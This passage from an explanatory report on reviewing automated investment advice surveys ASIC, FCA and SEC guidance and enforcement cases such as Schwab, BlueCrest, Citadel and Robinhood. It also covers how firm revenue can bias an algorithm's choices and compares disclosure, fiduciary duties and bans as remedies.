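ASIC's guide and the FCA's review, like the two American documents, applied existing duties. The SEC's staff mostly listed things a firm "may wish to consider". Ignoring these suggestions would not have broken any rule, but it would have made it harder for a firm to argue that it had met its fiduciary duty.

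ASIC's guide is the most useful to a reviewer because it specifies which documents a firm should have. These include design documents that explain an algorithm's purpose, scope and rules, with decision trees where relevant, and a record of each test and of how the firm fixed any defects. At least one person at the firm must understand the reasoning, risks and rules behind the algorithm, even if a supplier wrote it and nobody at the firm can read the code.

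The seven-year record of changes matters because a firm may find a fault years after it began. If Plover discovers in 2026 that its cap stopped working in 2023, it has to work out what each client would have received with a working cap. It can do so only if it knows which version of the software was live on each date. ASIC suggests storing the old versions electronically.

ASIC also wants a qualified person to read a sample of the advice, and says this shouldn't be a "tick-a-box" exercise. An experienced adviser reading twenty files might notice that a formula suits nobody over 70, which recomputing the formula can't reveal. ASIC expects frequent reviews when a service is new and closer scrutiny after any change to the algorithm.

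ASIC is more likely to scrutinise a service that gives every client a recommendation, because some applicants to any service should be paying off debt or need more complicated advice. An examiner can check this indicator without reading any code, by asking what share of applicants the service turned away last year. If it turned none away, the examiner has reason to test it with an invented client who has a large credit card balance. A high share is harder to interpret, since it might reflect careful filtering or a confusing questionnaire.

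The guide also covers insurance against claims. Unlike most human advisers, a flawed algorithm can harm thousands of clients in the same way, and an insurer may treat all the losses as a single claim. If a fault costs 10,000 clients $400 each, the losses total $4 million. If the insurer treats them as one claim and the policy pays at most $1 million per claim, the firm has to pay the other $3 million itself.

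The FCA, unlike ASIC, mostly reported on what firms had done. It reviewed seven firms that managed portfolios online, over half of the firms in that market, and three that gave one-off automated advice. Many of the portfolio managers didn't properly assess clients' knowledge, objectives or ability to bear losses. Some didn't ask about knowledge and experience because they thought their service suited everyone. Most couldn't show that their information about existing clients was adequate and up to date.

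The FCA also found cases in which an automated advice service recommended one transaction and the client made another. Some clients could disregard the advice without seeing a warning, and human advisers sometimes intervened without recording what they did. A reviewer who stopped at the recommendation screen would miss these problems, so the reviewer has to follow the invented client through to the purchase. Three firms are too few to say much about automated advice in general, but the seven portfolio managers are good evidence about the British market at the time. Many of the firms made significant changes after the FCA wrote to them.

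### The SEC's findings in 2021, and changes since

In November 2021 the SEC's examination staff published the results of a series of robo-adviser examinations. Nearly all the firms had received a deficiency letter, a list of problems to fix, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Spotlight on Robo-Advisers* (2021). Some firms had no policies for checking whether their algorithms worked as intended. Dinsmore's *Observations from Examinations of Advisers who Provide Electronic Investment Advice* also reports that firms failed to test whether their advice fitted clients' stated objectives. InvestmentNews' *SEC warns of widespread issues with robo-advice* (2021) quotes the staff as saying that some questionnaires collected "a very limited number of data points".

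InvestmentNews reported that the letters had gone to "almost every robo-adviser", but the finding covers only the firms that the staff examined. The high rate is also weak evidence of how much bad advice clients received, because a letter may concern a missing policy rather than harm to clients. The lack of testing is more worrying, because a firm that never compares its recommendations with its clients' objectives can't know how many are unsuitable, and neither can its examiner without making that comparison.

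The guidance written specifically for automated advisers has changed little. In September 2026, ASIC still listed its 2016 guide, *RG 255 Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients*. Minor amendments in 2021 and 2022 left its section on testing algorithms unchanged. In the US, the SEC tightened the conditions under which advisers can register with it on the basis that they operate only over the internet. Firms had to comply from March 2025, but the change doesn't require them to test their advice. The SEC's examination priorities for 2026 do include checking whether automated tools give advice that fits investors' profiles, and whether firms' operations match what they tell investors.

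The British change is more substantial. Since April 2026 the FCA has allowed firms to offer "targeted support", in which a firm suggests a product or course of action to a group of people in similar circumstances without assessing each person fully. A reviewer of such a service still needs invented clients, but has to test whether the software puts each one in the right group and whether the suggestion suits that group. For example, Dana might belong in a group of people saving for a house, and the reviewer would test whether her age and income could lead the software to put her in a group of long-term investors instead.

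### Five cases of faulty code or models

The five SEC cases below, which all ended in settled orders, show how these failures happen. Only Wealthfront and Betterment were robo-advisers. AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma managed money mainly for institutions, and the Aegon and Transamerica products were funds and similar investments. The faults in those other three cases could occur in any service that relies on a model.

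| Firm | Cause | How long it lasted | Effect on clients | What the firm paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg (2011) | Coding error, then concealment | Three years, from the error to its disclosure to clients | $217 million in losses | $217 million to clients, $25 million penalty |
| Aegon and Transamerica (2018) | Errors in models nobody had validated, then silence | About four years, 2011 to 2015 | Billions of dollars invested in products that used the models | $97.6 million, including penalties |
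| Wealthfront (2018) | Description didn't match the software | More than three years | Wash sales in at least 31% of enrolled accounts | $250,000 penalty |
| Betterment (2023) | Description didn't match the software; coding errors | Various periods, 2016 to 2019 | About $4 million in lost tax benefits | $9 million penalty, for distribution to clients |
| Two Sigma (2025) | Unauthorised changes through a known weakness | Over four years, from discovery to repair | $165 million repaid to funds and accounts | $90 million in penalties |

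#### Errors

AXA Rosenberg's mistake entered its code in April 2007, according to InvestmentNews' *Axa pays $240M to settle claim it hid flaw in quant model*. It disabled one of the model's main components for controlling risk and affected more than 600 client portfolios, as the SEC later reported. According to the SEC's order, the mistake arose because one part of the software supplied some risks as decimals, while the part that built the portfolios needed percentages.

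Suppose an industry-wide risk is 20% and a risk specific to one company is 30%. If the software receives these as 0.20 and 30, the industry risk looks 150 times smaller than the company risk, so the software will do little to spread investments across industries.

A paired test would probably have caught this before release. The tester gives the model two portfolios with the same company-specific risks, one spread across ten industries and one entirely in banks. If the model rates them as almost equally risky, something is wrong. Performance figures are a much weaker check, because many things can make a fund underperform for two years. When clients complained, AXA Rosenberg blamed causes other than the error.

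The errors at Aegon and Transamerica had a more basic cause. An inexperienced junior analyst at Aegon's US investment manager developed the models alone, and the firms sold products based on them without first confirming that the models worked. A second person could have rebuilt each model from its written description and compared the two versions' output on the same data. Bank supervisors asked for independent validation in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, issued the year the SEC says the misconduct began, but it didn't apply to investment advisers.

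#### Descriptions that didn't match the software

Wealthfront and Betterment offered tax-loss harvesting. The software sells an investment that has fallen in value and buys a similar one, so that the client can deduct the loss from taxable gains. If a client paid $10,000 for an ETF now worth $8,000, selling it produces a $2,000 loss, which can save $500 in tax at a 25% rate.

US tax law disallows the loss for now if the client buys the same or a substantially identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale. This is called a wash sale. If the client's account buys back 40% of the ETF shares it sold within that period, the client can't yet deduct $800 of the loss, and the immediate tax saving falls from $500 to $300.

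Wealthfront told clients it would monitor their accounts for trades that might cause wash sales, but it didn't. The firm could have caught this with a simple search for purchases of the same ETF in the same account within 30 days of each sale that harvested a loss. The 31% figure in the SEC's order may exaggerate the harm, though, because it includes accounts with only one small wash sale, and clients can often use the disallowed loss later.

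Betterment's description was accurate until the software changed. It had scanned clients' accounts for losses every day, and then began scanning every other day without telling clients. If an ETF fell on Tuesday and recovered on Wednesday, a service that scanned on Monday and Wednesday would miss the loss. The reviewer only has to count the scans in the system's log. A year has about 250 trading days, so a log with 125 scans contradicts a description that promises daily ones. The SEC staff's 2017 suggestion that firms consider disclosing material changes to their code covers this situation closely. (Firms that claim to use AI and don't are the extreme case, because there is no software behind the description at all.)

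Betterment also failed to disclose a programming constraint that affected some clients, and two coding errors stopped the software from harvesting some clients' losses. A test account with a known loss would have exposed such an error if the account had the features that triggered it. Clients had little chance of noticing the problem themselves, because their statements didn't show trades the software had failed to make and the amounts were small. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in total through missed tax deductions, an average of at most about $160 each.

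#### Unauthorised changes

By March 2019, Two Sigma's staff had recognised weaknesses in some of its investment models that could reduce clients' returns, according to the SEC. The firm didn't address them until August 2023. Staff could edit the database that held the models' settings, so a model could change after the firm had approved it. One employee altered more than a dozen models without authorisation, and Two Sigma made investment decisions on the basis of the altered settings. (The penalties also covered a separate breach of the rule that protects whistleblowers.)

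The firm needed to compare the live settings with the approved ones every night and report any difference to someone who couldn't edit the settings. That would have exposed the first unauthorised change within a day. Testing the models before release wouldn't have helped, because the changes came afterwards. A reviewer can also test the permissions directly by logging in as a model builder and trying to change a setting in an approved model, which should fail.

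Even so, detection was only part of Two Sigma's problem. Its staff had already found the weakness, but the firm did not fix it for more than four years. A list of known faults, with an owner and a deadline for each, would have helped more than another test.

#### Concealment

Barr Rosenberg, AXA Rosenberg's co-founder, learned of the coding error in June 2009. According to the SEC (2011), he told others to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately, and in October he denied to the board that the model had any significant errors. The company told clients that the model was controlling risk correctly. Rosenberg later accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the industry, without admitting or denying the findings.

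By then the error had gone undetected for about 26 months, and clients learned of it about ten months after Rosenberg did. The SEC's announcements don't divide the $217 million between the two periods, so it isn't clear how much prompt disclosure would have saved. Aegon and Transamerica's conduct was simpler. When they learned that their models contained errors, they stopped using the models without telling investors why.

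Testing the software can't catch concealment, because the people hiding the result already know it. The best protection is to send test results to someone who doesn't depend on the model's author. When AXA Rosenberg's board asked about the model's performance, the man who had created the model gave the answer. A validator who reported directly to the board could have contradicted him. As it was, the firm disclosed the error to SEC examiners in late March 2010, after it learned that they were coming.

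## Finding an algorithm that serves the firm at the client's expense

A coding error usually costs both the firm and its clients money, so the firm has a reason to fix it once someone finds it. But if the software favors the firm at its clients' expense because of a conflict of interest, the firm has a reason to leave it as it is.

### How a conflict gets into the software

The firm's interest can affect an algorithm's choices in at least five places:

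| Where | Invented example | What a reviewer can try |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The software ranks funds partly by what the firm earns from them | Set the firm's earnings to zero and run it again |
| Fixed constraint | Every portfolio must hold at least 10% in cash at the firm's own bank | Remove the minimum and compare portfolios with the same risk |
| Available products | The software can choose only the group's own funds | Add similar funds from other companies |
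| Default setting | Dividends go into the group's cash account unless the client changes this | Make new clients choose, and count how many pick that account |
| Order routing | Orders go only to market makers that pay the broker | Compare prices with those from market makers that don't pay |

The firm's revenue appears in the formula only when the conflict is in the objective. In the other cases, a manager may have considered revenue when setting the cash minimum or choosing the list of funds. The software then finds the best result for the client within those limits, and a reviewer who reads the code won't see any mention of revenue.

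A simple objective with a conflict in it looks like this:

score = client benefit + w × firm revenue

The weight w is how much a dollar for the firm counts compared with a dollar for the client. Suppose Plover, the invented robo-adviser, must choose between two share funds for a client with $20,000 and expects each to gain $1,000 in a year before fees. An outside fund charges 0.10%, or $20. A fund run by Plover's own group charges 0.105%, or $21, and the group keeps the whole fee.

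| Weight on revenue | Outside fund's score | Group fund's score | Plover chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980.00 | 979.00 | Outside fund |
| 0.04 | 980.00 | 979.84 | Outside fund |
| 0.05 | 980.00 | 980.05 | Group fund |

The choice changes once w exceeds the client's loss divided by the firm's extra revenue, which here is 1/21, or about 0.048. Each client loses only $1 a year, but across a million similar accounts, clients would lose $1 million and the group would collect an extra $21 million.

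A weight of 0.05 would not make Plover choose a group fund that charged 0.30%. The client would lose $40 and the group would earn $60, so w would have to exceed 0.67. A reviewer who tests the software only with obviously bad products will therefore miss a small weight, and should also include products that are almost equally good for the client.

Plover could defend any single choice between such close products, since nobody can predict a fund's return to the nearest dollar, but a pattern of choices is harder to defend. Suppose the group's funds are slightly better than the alternative as often as they are slightly worse. In 1,000 independent close cases, unbiased software should pick them about 500 times, and the number would usually fall between 469 and 531. If the software picks them 900 times, its choices are biased towards the group.

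To check whether an algorithm chooses the group's fund because of the revenue it brings in, a reviewer can run the algorithm twice, changing only that fund's revenue figure. If the choice changes, revenue caused the change. This test can't detect a revenue target that somebody has already turned into a fixed rule, or a bias toward a sponsor that a language model picked up in training.

### Schwab's cash

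In March 2015 Charles Schwab, a large US broker, launched a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee. Its model portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. It had set the cash levels in advance so that the bank would earn at least a certain amount.

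Schwab gave clients a different explanation. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018 attributed the cash level to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. Caution is therefore a poor explanation for these amounts, although cautious investors normally hold some cash.

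Schwab also advertised "no hidden fees". Its internal models showed that when other investments outperformed cash, the cash in clients' portfolios would reduce their returns by about as much as an advisory fee would. The SEC's enforcement director said the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay affected clients $187 million to settle the case. About $52 million was repaid gains and interest, and the other $135 million was a penalty. Michael Kitces, a financial blogger quoted by ThinkAdvisor, compared the payment with the 0.25% a year that most robo-advisers earn. At that rate, a firm would have to manage about $75 billion for a year to collect $187 million.

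*Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* defended the design on the grounds that clients could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting Schwab hold some of their money in cash. Schwab said it didn't hide that it earned revenue from its services and that it had addressed the SEC's concerns years earlier. By then, its disclosures told clients that the cash lowered performance "under certain market conditions", a milder description than the "most market conditions" in the SEC's findings. The cash still went to Schwab's own bank, and clients agreed to this by enrolling.

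### Idle cash compared with a fee

The yearly cost of holding cash is easy to calculate:

cost = cash held × (return on other investments − interest on the cash)

Take an invented portfolio of $100,000 in which cash earns 0.5%. An explicit fee of 0.25% would cost the client $250 a year. The cash would have these effects:

| Cash held | Other investments gain 2% | Other investments gain 5% | Other investments lose 10% |
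|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | Costs $90 | Costs $270 | Saves $630 |
| $15,000 | Costs $225 | Costs $675 | Saves $1,575 |
| $29,400 | Costs $441 | Costs $1,323 | Saves $3,087 |

With $6,000 in cash, the client would be better off paying the fee only if other investments beat cash by more than about 4.2 percentage points, but with $29,400, a gap of 0.85 points is enough. Part of the extra return in the 5% column compensates for added risk, so counting all of it as a hidden fee would be unfair. The 2% column is probably the better guide for a cautious client, who might otherwise hold safe bonds. Schwab's own analysis is stronger evidence than this table because it held risk constant.

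Charging clients by having them hold cash can also be wasteful. Suppose the bank lends the cash at 2.5%, two percentage points more than it pays the client. On $15,000 it makes $300. In a year when other investments gain 5%, the client gives up $675. A $300 fee would earn the bank the same amount and leave the client $375 better off. In a bad year the cash helps the client, so the client pays mostly in good years, when a somewhat smaller gain is easy to overlook.

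An examiner can use the bank's margin to test whether revenue determines the cash level. If the firm wants $250 from this account and the bank earns a margin of two percentage points, the account needs to hold $12,500 in cash. If the margin falls to one point, it needs to hold $25,000, even though the client's age, goals and attitude to risk haven't changed. The examiner can ask for every past change to the cash level and check whether the dates match changes in the bank's margin.

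### BlueCrest's copying algorithm

BlueCrest, a hedge fund manager based in Britain, had a conflict of interest in how it divided its traders between two funds. In October 2011 it launched a fund for its partners and employees. According to the FCA, it had moved 28 portfolio managers there from its main client fund by the end of 2015. BlueCrest allocated much of the client fund's capital to RMT, a partly automated system that copied some of the traders' positions at least a day later.

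BlueCrest had reason to expect lower returns for the client fund. Before the internal fund opened, tests on past data had shown that moving traders to it could reduce those returns, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Internal reports estimated that RMT would aim to capture 70–80% of the traders' profits, but it captured less. A report on RMT's first year found that it sometimes, in effect, copied trades three days late, and that each day of delay reduced profit by 8%. RMT also left out many strategies, such as trades that open and close within a day.

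The algorithm could still earn BlueCrest more. The SEC (2020) found that the firm kept a larger share of any performance fees from the algorithm than from live traders. Suppose a fund charges 20% of profits and pays half of that fee to the trader (both figures are invented). If a trader makes $10 million, investors keep $8 million, and the trader and the firm get $1 million each. If an algorithm makes only $7.5 million, investors keep $6 million, but the firm gets the whole $1.5 million fee, which is 50% more than it earned from the trader.

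The executives who assigned traders to funds also owned 93% of the internal fund. Their stake in it peaked at $1.79 billion, compared with about $619 million in the client fund. BlueCrest relied on these executives' legal duty to investors as its main protection against the conflict. The FCA concluded that this protection was ineffective and made the conflict worse.

In June 2013 US bond yields jumped and the client fund lost about $305.5 million, of which about $137 million came through RMT. The following month the internal fund cut its allocation to RMT by almost $3 billion, and in August it stopped using RMT. The client fund kept using it, and by October had almost 30% of its capital there. An examiner can find this kind of difference in allocation records without understanding the algorithm. The difference doesn't prove that BlueCrest considered RMT inferior, because the internal fund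 had also failed a cash stress test, and RMT lost the client fund only about $4.3 million over 2013 as a whole.

From July 2012, BlueCrest's own register of conflicts listed the allocation of traders and capital between funds as a "high" conflict and recorded that no relevant prospectus disclosed it. Yet in February 2013 the firm assured the FCA that it managed its conflicts effectively. Its compliance staff weren't actively aware of who had money in the internal fund.

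The arrangement came to light by accident after a consultant who vetted funds for investors saw a reference to the internal fund during a visit in January 2014. BlueCrest did not answer all of the consultant's questions, and the consultant downgraded the client fund for poor disclosure. Newspapers reported the story, and many investors then withdrew their money.

BlueCrest settled with the SEC in 2020 for $170 million. In October 2025, after a long court fight over the FCA's power to demand compensation, it agreed to pay another $101 million to investors outside the US (FCA, 2025). BlueCrest said it had settled to "draw a line under the matter" (Claims Journal, *Platt’s BlueCrest Agrees to Pay Out $101 Million to Investors*, 2025).

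### Citadel Securities' two price feeds

Citadel Securities is a wholesaler, so it often takes the other side of a private investor's trade. The SEC (2017) found that from late 2007 to January 2010 two of Citadel's algorithms acted on differences between the public price feed and feeds Citadel bought directly from some exchanges. The public feed combines the best prices from all the exchanges. The direct feeds could arrive a few milliseconds earlier and included offers for fewer than 100 shares.

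One algorithm, FastFill, acted when a direct feed showed a better price than the public one. For example, if a customer wanted to buy 100 shares when the public price was $10.01 and a direct feed showed $10.00, FastFill sold the customer the shares at $10.01, often with a small discount. With a discount of a tenth of a cent a share, the customer paid $1,000.90, 90 cents more than at the better price.

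The other algorithm, SmartProvide, acted when the public price was better than the one on a direct feed. For example, if a customer was buying and the public feed showed $10.01 while a direct feed showed $10.02, SmartProvide displayed an order to buy at, say, $10.00 for up to five seconds instead of taking the $10.01. About 18% of the shares traded this way, which saved those customers at least a cent a share. Citadel then decided again how to fill the rest, and some of those customers got a worse price than they would have at the start. If each successful share saved exactly one cent, customers as a group were worse off if they lost an average of more than about 0.22 cents a share on the other 82%.

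Citadel had told some of the customers' brokers that a market order would buy at the best price "currently available in the marketplace". A reviewer would have struggled to disprove this from public data, because whenever Citadel filled an order itself, it matched or beat the public price at that moment, and the better price was visible only on the direct feeds.

Random sampling wouldn't have helped much either. An industry study cited by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) found that for most shares the feeds are identical 99.9% of the time, or all but 23 seconds of the trading day. A reviewer needs to find the moments when the feeds differ and check what the algorithm did then.

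Averages could also hide the harm. FastFill filled whole orders at the public price even when the exchanges displayed too few shares at that price, so it improved the overall price for many larger orders, but many smaller orders did worse. If 90 small orders lose $1 each and ten large ones gain $12 each, the average order gains 30 cents even though 90% of the orders lose money. The reviewer should therefore compare orders of similar size.

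FastFill executed about 2.7 million orders between June 2008 and January 2010, and SmartProvide handled about 690,000. Citadel repaid $5.2 million in gains, roughly $1.50 per order, and also paid interest and a $16 million penalty. Few customers would notice $1.50 on a share purchase, and a customer who did would have needed data from the exchanges to prove it.

### Robinhood's router

Robinhood's case involved much larger differences in price. In 2016 the broker negotiated with wholesalers over what they would pay for its customers' orders. Some warned that higher payments would leave less money for price improvement for customers. One said that large brokers typically obtained four times as much for their customers as for themselves. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), Robinhood negotiated roughly the opposite split, so a customer would get about 20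 cents of every $1 shared out instead of 80.

In 2017 Robinhood built a router that sent each order to the wholesaler with the best record of price improvement in that share over the previous 30 days. This was a sensible objective for customers, but the router could choose only among wholesalers that had agreed to pay Robinhood's high rates. When one of them said it would pay only a lower rate, Robinhood stopped sending it orders. A reviewer who tested only the router could have found that it chose the best available wholesaler every time.

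The conflict became clear when Robinhood compared itself with other brokers. A committee had met at least monthly since 2016 and could see that customers were getting little price improvement, but nobody compared the results with other brokers' until October 2018. A fuller analysis in March 2019 found that orders for more than 500 shares lost over $15 each on average compared with rival brokers. Those brokers charged a commission of about $5, so customers placing such orders would have been over $10 better off on average with one of them.

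The SEC put customers' total loss on certain orders between October 2016 and June 2019 at $34.1 million, after subtracting the commissions that rival brokers would have charged. On small orders, though, customers may well have saved more in commission than they lost in price improvement.

Robinhood's website claimed from October 2018 that the quality of its trades matched or beat that of other major brokers. Robinhood removed the claim in June 2019, after SEC examiners questioned it. For several years it had also left payments from wholesalers out of its main explanation of how it made money, and told customer service staff to avoid the subject. It paid a $65 million penalty.

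### Which evidence to ask for

Revenue records are a good place to start, because a firm needs them for its accounts anyway. An examiner can ask what the firm earns from each option its software may choose. The examiner can also ask who set each fixed number in the software and why. High revenue doesn't prove that an option is bad for clients, but it can help the examiner decide which options to investigate.

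Internal forecasts are stronger evidence because they can show both the harm and the firm's knowledge of it, as they did at Schwab and BlueCrest. But they exist only if somebody at the firm made them. Robinhood, for example, didn't compare itself with its rivals for two years. As part of the settlement, the SEC made it hire a consultant to check, among other things, that its procedures required staff to regularly compare its payments and prices with those of other brokers.

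An examiner who finds no forecast can still compare the algorithm's results with an alternative, but the result depends largely on which alternative the examiner chooses. Citadel's trades looked fine when compared with the public price, as did Robinhood's router when compared with the wholesalers that paid Robinhood. A fair comparison has to include options from which the firm earns less. At BlueCrest, that option was the live traders, whose profits the firm already compared with RMT's.

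Customer outcomes are the most convincing evidence of harm, but they can take a long time to accumulate. Suppose a conflict costs clients 0.25% a year, and a portfolio's return typically differs from a fair benchmark's by two percentage points a year for unrelated reasons. A reviewer would need about 256 years of returns to distinguish the cost clearly from chance. Orders are easier to judge because there are many more of them. If a conflict costs $1.50 an order and unrelated differences are typically $20, about 700 orders are enough. Examiners can therefore rely on outcomes to check an order router, but for a portfolio they usually need the firm's forecasts or a direct test of the software.

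### What the regulators charged

The SEC's cases against Schwab, BlueCrest and Citadel mainly concerned what the firms had said or left out. The SEC didn't bar robo-advisers from keeping clients' cash at their own banks, or managers from running one fund for clients and another for staff. Seward & Kissel wrote that the BlueCrest case doesn't prevent managers from running the same strategies in both kinds of fund with proper disclosure.

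The SEC went further with Robinhood, finding that it had breached its duty of best execution as well as made misleading statements. But the breach was a failure to properly review the quality of its trades, and the SEC's rules allow payment for order flow if the broker discloses it and still seeks the best terms for customers. The payments continued after the settlement, and Global Trading's *Robinhood hit with US$45m SEC fine as market maker payments surge* later reported that they were rising fast.

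Investors had less success challenging Schwab's design directly. Six days before the SEC announced its settlement, a federal judge dismissed their class action, which alleged that Schwab breached its fiduciary duty by putting too much of their money in cash. The dismissal doesn't establish that the cash levels were fair.

The FCA came closest to judging the arrangement itself. It found that BlueCrest had failed to manage its conflict fairly, partly because people with money in the internal fund decided which traders the fund got. But the FCA objected to BlueCrest's controls and disclosures, and didn't hold that the internal fund or the algorithm was unlawful.

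A reviewer should therefore collect a firm's promises as carefully as its code, because a mismatch between the two has been the easiest violation to charge. This leaves open whether disclosure protects clients well enough. If Schwab had told clients from the start that its bank's revenue determined their cash holdings, the SEC would probably have had to argue that the design itself breached the firm's duty to them, which is a harder case to win.

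## Choosing between disclosure, a duty and a ban

Regulators have three main remedies for a conflict of interest. They can require the firm to disclose it to the customer, require the firm to act in the customer's interest despite it, or ban the payment that creates it. The remedies differ in who has to deal with the conflict and in what happens when nobody checks that the firm complies.

### One payment under each remedy

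Suppose Plover, the invented robo-adviser, can put a customer's $20,000 into either of two funds that hold the same shares. Fund A charges 0.20% a year, or $40, and pays Plover nothing. Fund B charges 0.30%, or $60, and passes $40 of that to Plover.

Plover's software scores each fund as the customer's expected gain plus 60 cents for every dollar Plover earns. If both funds gain $1,000 before fees, Fund A scores 960 and Fund B scores higher, at 964 (940 plus 24). The customer loses $20 a year by holding Fund B instead of Fund A. If the shares grow by 5% a year before fees, the loss comes to about $970 after 20 years. With 100,000 such customers, Plover collects $4 million a year.

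Disclosure doesn't change the formula. Plover could write that it "may receive payments from some funds", and the customer would learn almost nothing. It would be better for Plover to disclose that it gets $40 a year from this fund and that a matching fund costs $20 less. The customer would still have to read the notice, believe it and bother to switch for $20. If one customer in ten switches, Plover keeps $3.6 million.

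Under a duty to act in the customer's interest, Plover couldn't justify Fund B, because the funds are identical and Fund B costs more. But real funds are rarely identical. If Plover could plausibly expect Fund B's managers to earn the customer an extra $16 a year, the customer's loss would shrink to $4, and a regulator would struggle to prove that Plover chose Fund B because of the payment.

A ban cuts Plover's revenue from both funds to zero, so the weight of 60 cents no longer affects which fund the software recommends. Nobody has to prove a motive. But Plover must replace the $4 million, and it might charge each customer $40 directly. If Fund B then cut its charge to 0.10%, because it no longer paid Plover, the customer would pay $20 to the fund and $40 to Plover, the same $60 as before. The customer still gains, because Plover's revenue can no longer lead the software to recommend a worse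 fund, and because the price of the advice is now visible.

### Whether disclosure helps the customer

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). In the experiment, some participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Others acted as advisers, who could inspect the jar more closely and suggest a value. Advisers paid more when the guesses were accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers paid more when the guesses were high suggested $20.16 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 if they did.

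After a disclosure, the guessers discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so they guessed less accurately and earned less. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect and feel less guilty about biased advice once the other person has been warned.

Later experiments are more mixed. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports that result from a different advice game. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to decline. Disclosure may therefore improve a firm's behaviour even if customers ignore it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because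 refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private.

Some of these findings probably don't apply to software, because Plover's formula can't feel guilt and a customer using a phone alone has nobody to offend. The managers who chose the weight of 60 cents might feel freer to raise it once the lawyers have added a warning, but these experiments didn't test that.

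Customers can also misread an honest disclosure. Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two loans. About 90% could identify the cheaper one. When the cheaper loan came with a notice of the broker's compensation, only around two-thirds could, apparently because many mistook the compensation for an additional cost.

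A disclosure rule that covers only some products can shift the conflict of interest to the others. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, sent trained people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents mostly recommended unsuitable products that paid them well. After the regulator made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, they recommended that type less often and instead recommended products with high commissions they did not have to disclose. Plover could do the same by moving customers from funds into cash at an affiliated bank.

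The evidence for duties is more encouraging. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied US sales of variable annuities, retirement products that combine investments with insurance. Sales of high-cost variable annuities fell by 52% after the Department of Labor moved to impose a fiduciary duty on brokers who advise on retirement accounts, even though a court struck the rule down in 2018. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared US states where courts hold brokers to a fiduciary duty with states where they don't, and found that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns on annuities by about a quarter of a percentage point. Both studies cover only annuities sold by people, so they are indirect evidence about algorithms.

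### The SEC's 2023 proposal

In July 2023 the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) proposed going beyond disclosure for software that firms use with investors. The commissioners voted three to two to issue the proposal (Powell, 2023). It covered much more than predictive data analytics, which is software that finds patterns in data to predict or influence what people do.

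It applied to any computational method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes", provided that a broker-dealer or investment adviser used it in dealing with investors. The SEC gave examples on both sides of the line:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| A tool that recommends investments | A web page that shows a balance and past performance |
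| A spreadsheet that uses past correlations to suggest a mix of assets | A model that predicts approval for an affiliate's credit card |
| A bought-in language tool that drafts advertisements for the firm | A chatbot that resets passwords |
| Game-like prompts that nudge people to trade | Software that routes customers' orders |

The last exclusion is surprising because Robinhood's order router had one of the clearest conflicts of interest that the SEC had found in an algorithm. It sent orders only to wholesalers that paid Robinhood's high rates, yet the proposal would have left that conflict to the existing duty of best execution.

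A firm would have had to find every conflict, meaning any case in which the technology took the firm's interest into account, however small the weight. It would then have had to determine whether each conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors' and, if so, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

The second task was to separate harmless conflicts from harmful ones. In one of the SEC's examples, an adviser's model calculates both the client's likely return and the adviser's performance fee. The adviser does not have to address this conflict if the client does equally well whether or not the model includes the fee. But if the model excludes good investments because the fee would be too small, the adviser must address it.

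Firms had to test each technology before first using it, before any material modification and periodically afterwards. The SEC let them choose the method and frequency. A firm could test a simple spreadsheet by reading the formulas to check whether revenue affected the result. For complex systems, the SEC suggested A/B testing, which for Plover means a paired test with Fund B's payment set to zero. Models that drift as they process new data would need more frequent tests. A firm that couldn't inspect a model's workings was still responsible for the model, and in practice might have had to stop using it.

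Plover could eliminate the conflict by ending its deal with Fund B or removing the payments from the software's data. It couldn't replace the payments with another figure that tracked them. It could instead keep the data and neutralise the conflict with a counterweight, such as more emphasis on cost.

Counterweights are hard to get right. Suppose Plover doubles the weight on the customer's gain. Fund A now scores 1,920 and Fund B scores 1,904, so the software makes the right choice. But if Fund B charged 0.25% and still paid Plover $40, it would score 1,924. The software would then choose Fund B even though it costs the customer $10 more, because doubling the weight only halves the bias. Plover would have to test many close pairs to find this out, whereas deleting the payment data removes the bias for every pair.

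The proposal also required a written description of each technology's conflicts, along with dates, test methods and results.

### Objections and replies

Robinhood (2024) summarised its objections in a letter to the CFTC. It argued that the rule would catch basic spreadsheets, calculators and graphic design as well as advanced AI, and that firms would stop offering useful tools because they couldn't meet the requirements. Many of its customers apparently agreed, since the SEC's *Letter Type B* is a form letter in which self-described Robinhood users call the proposal overly broad. (A form letter shows that people were willing to send it, and little else.)

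The SEC had indeed meant to include spreadsheets. Its answer was that simple technology needed only a simple review. That is reasonable for testing but less so for paperwork, as the SEC's own estimates show:

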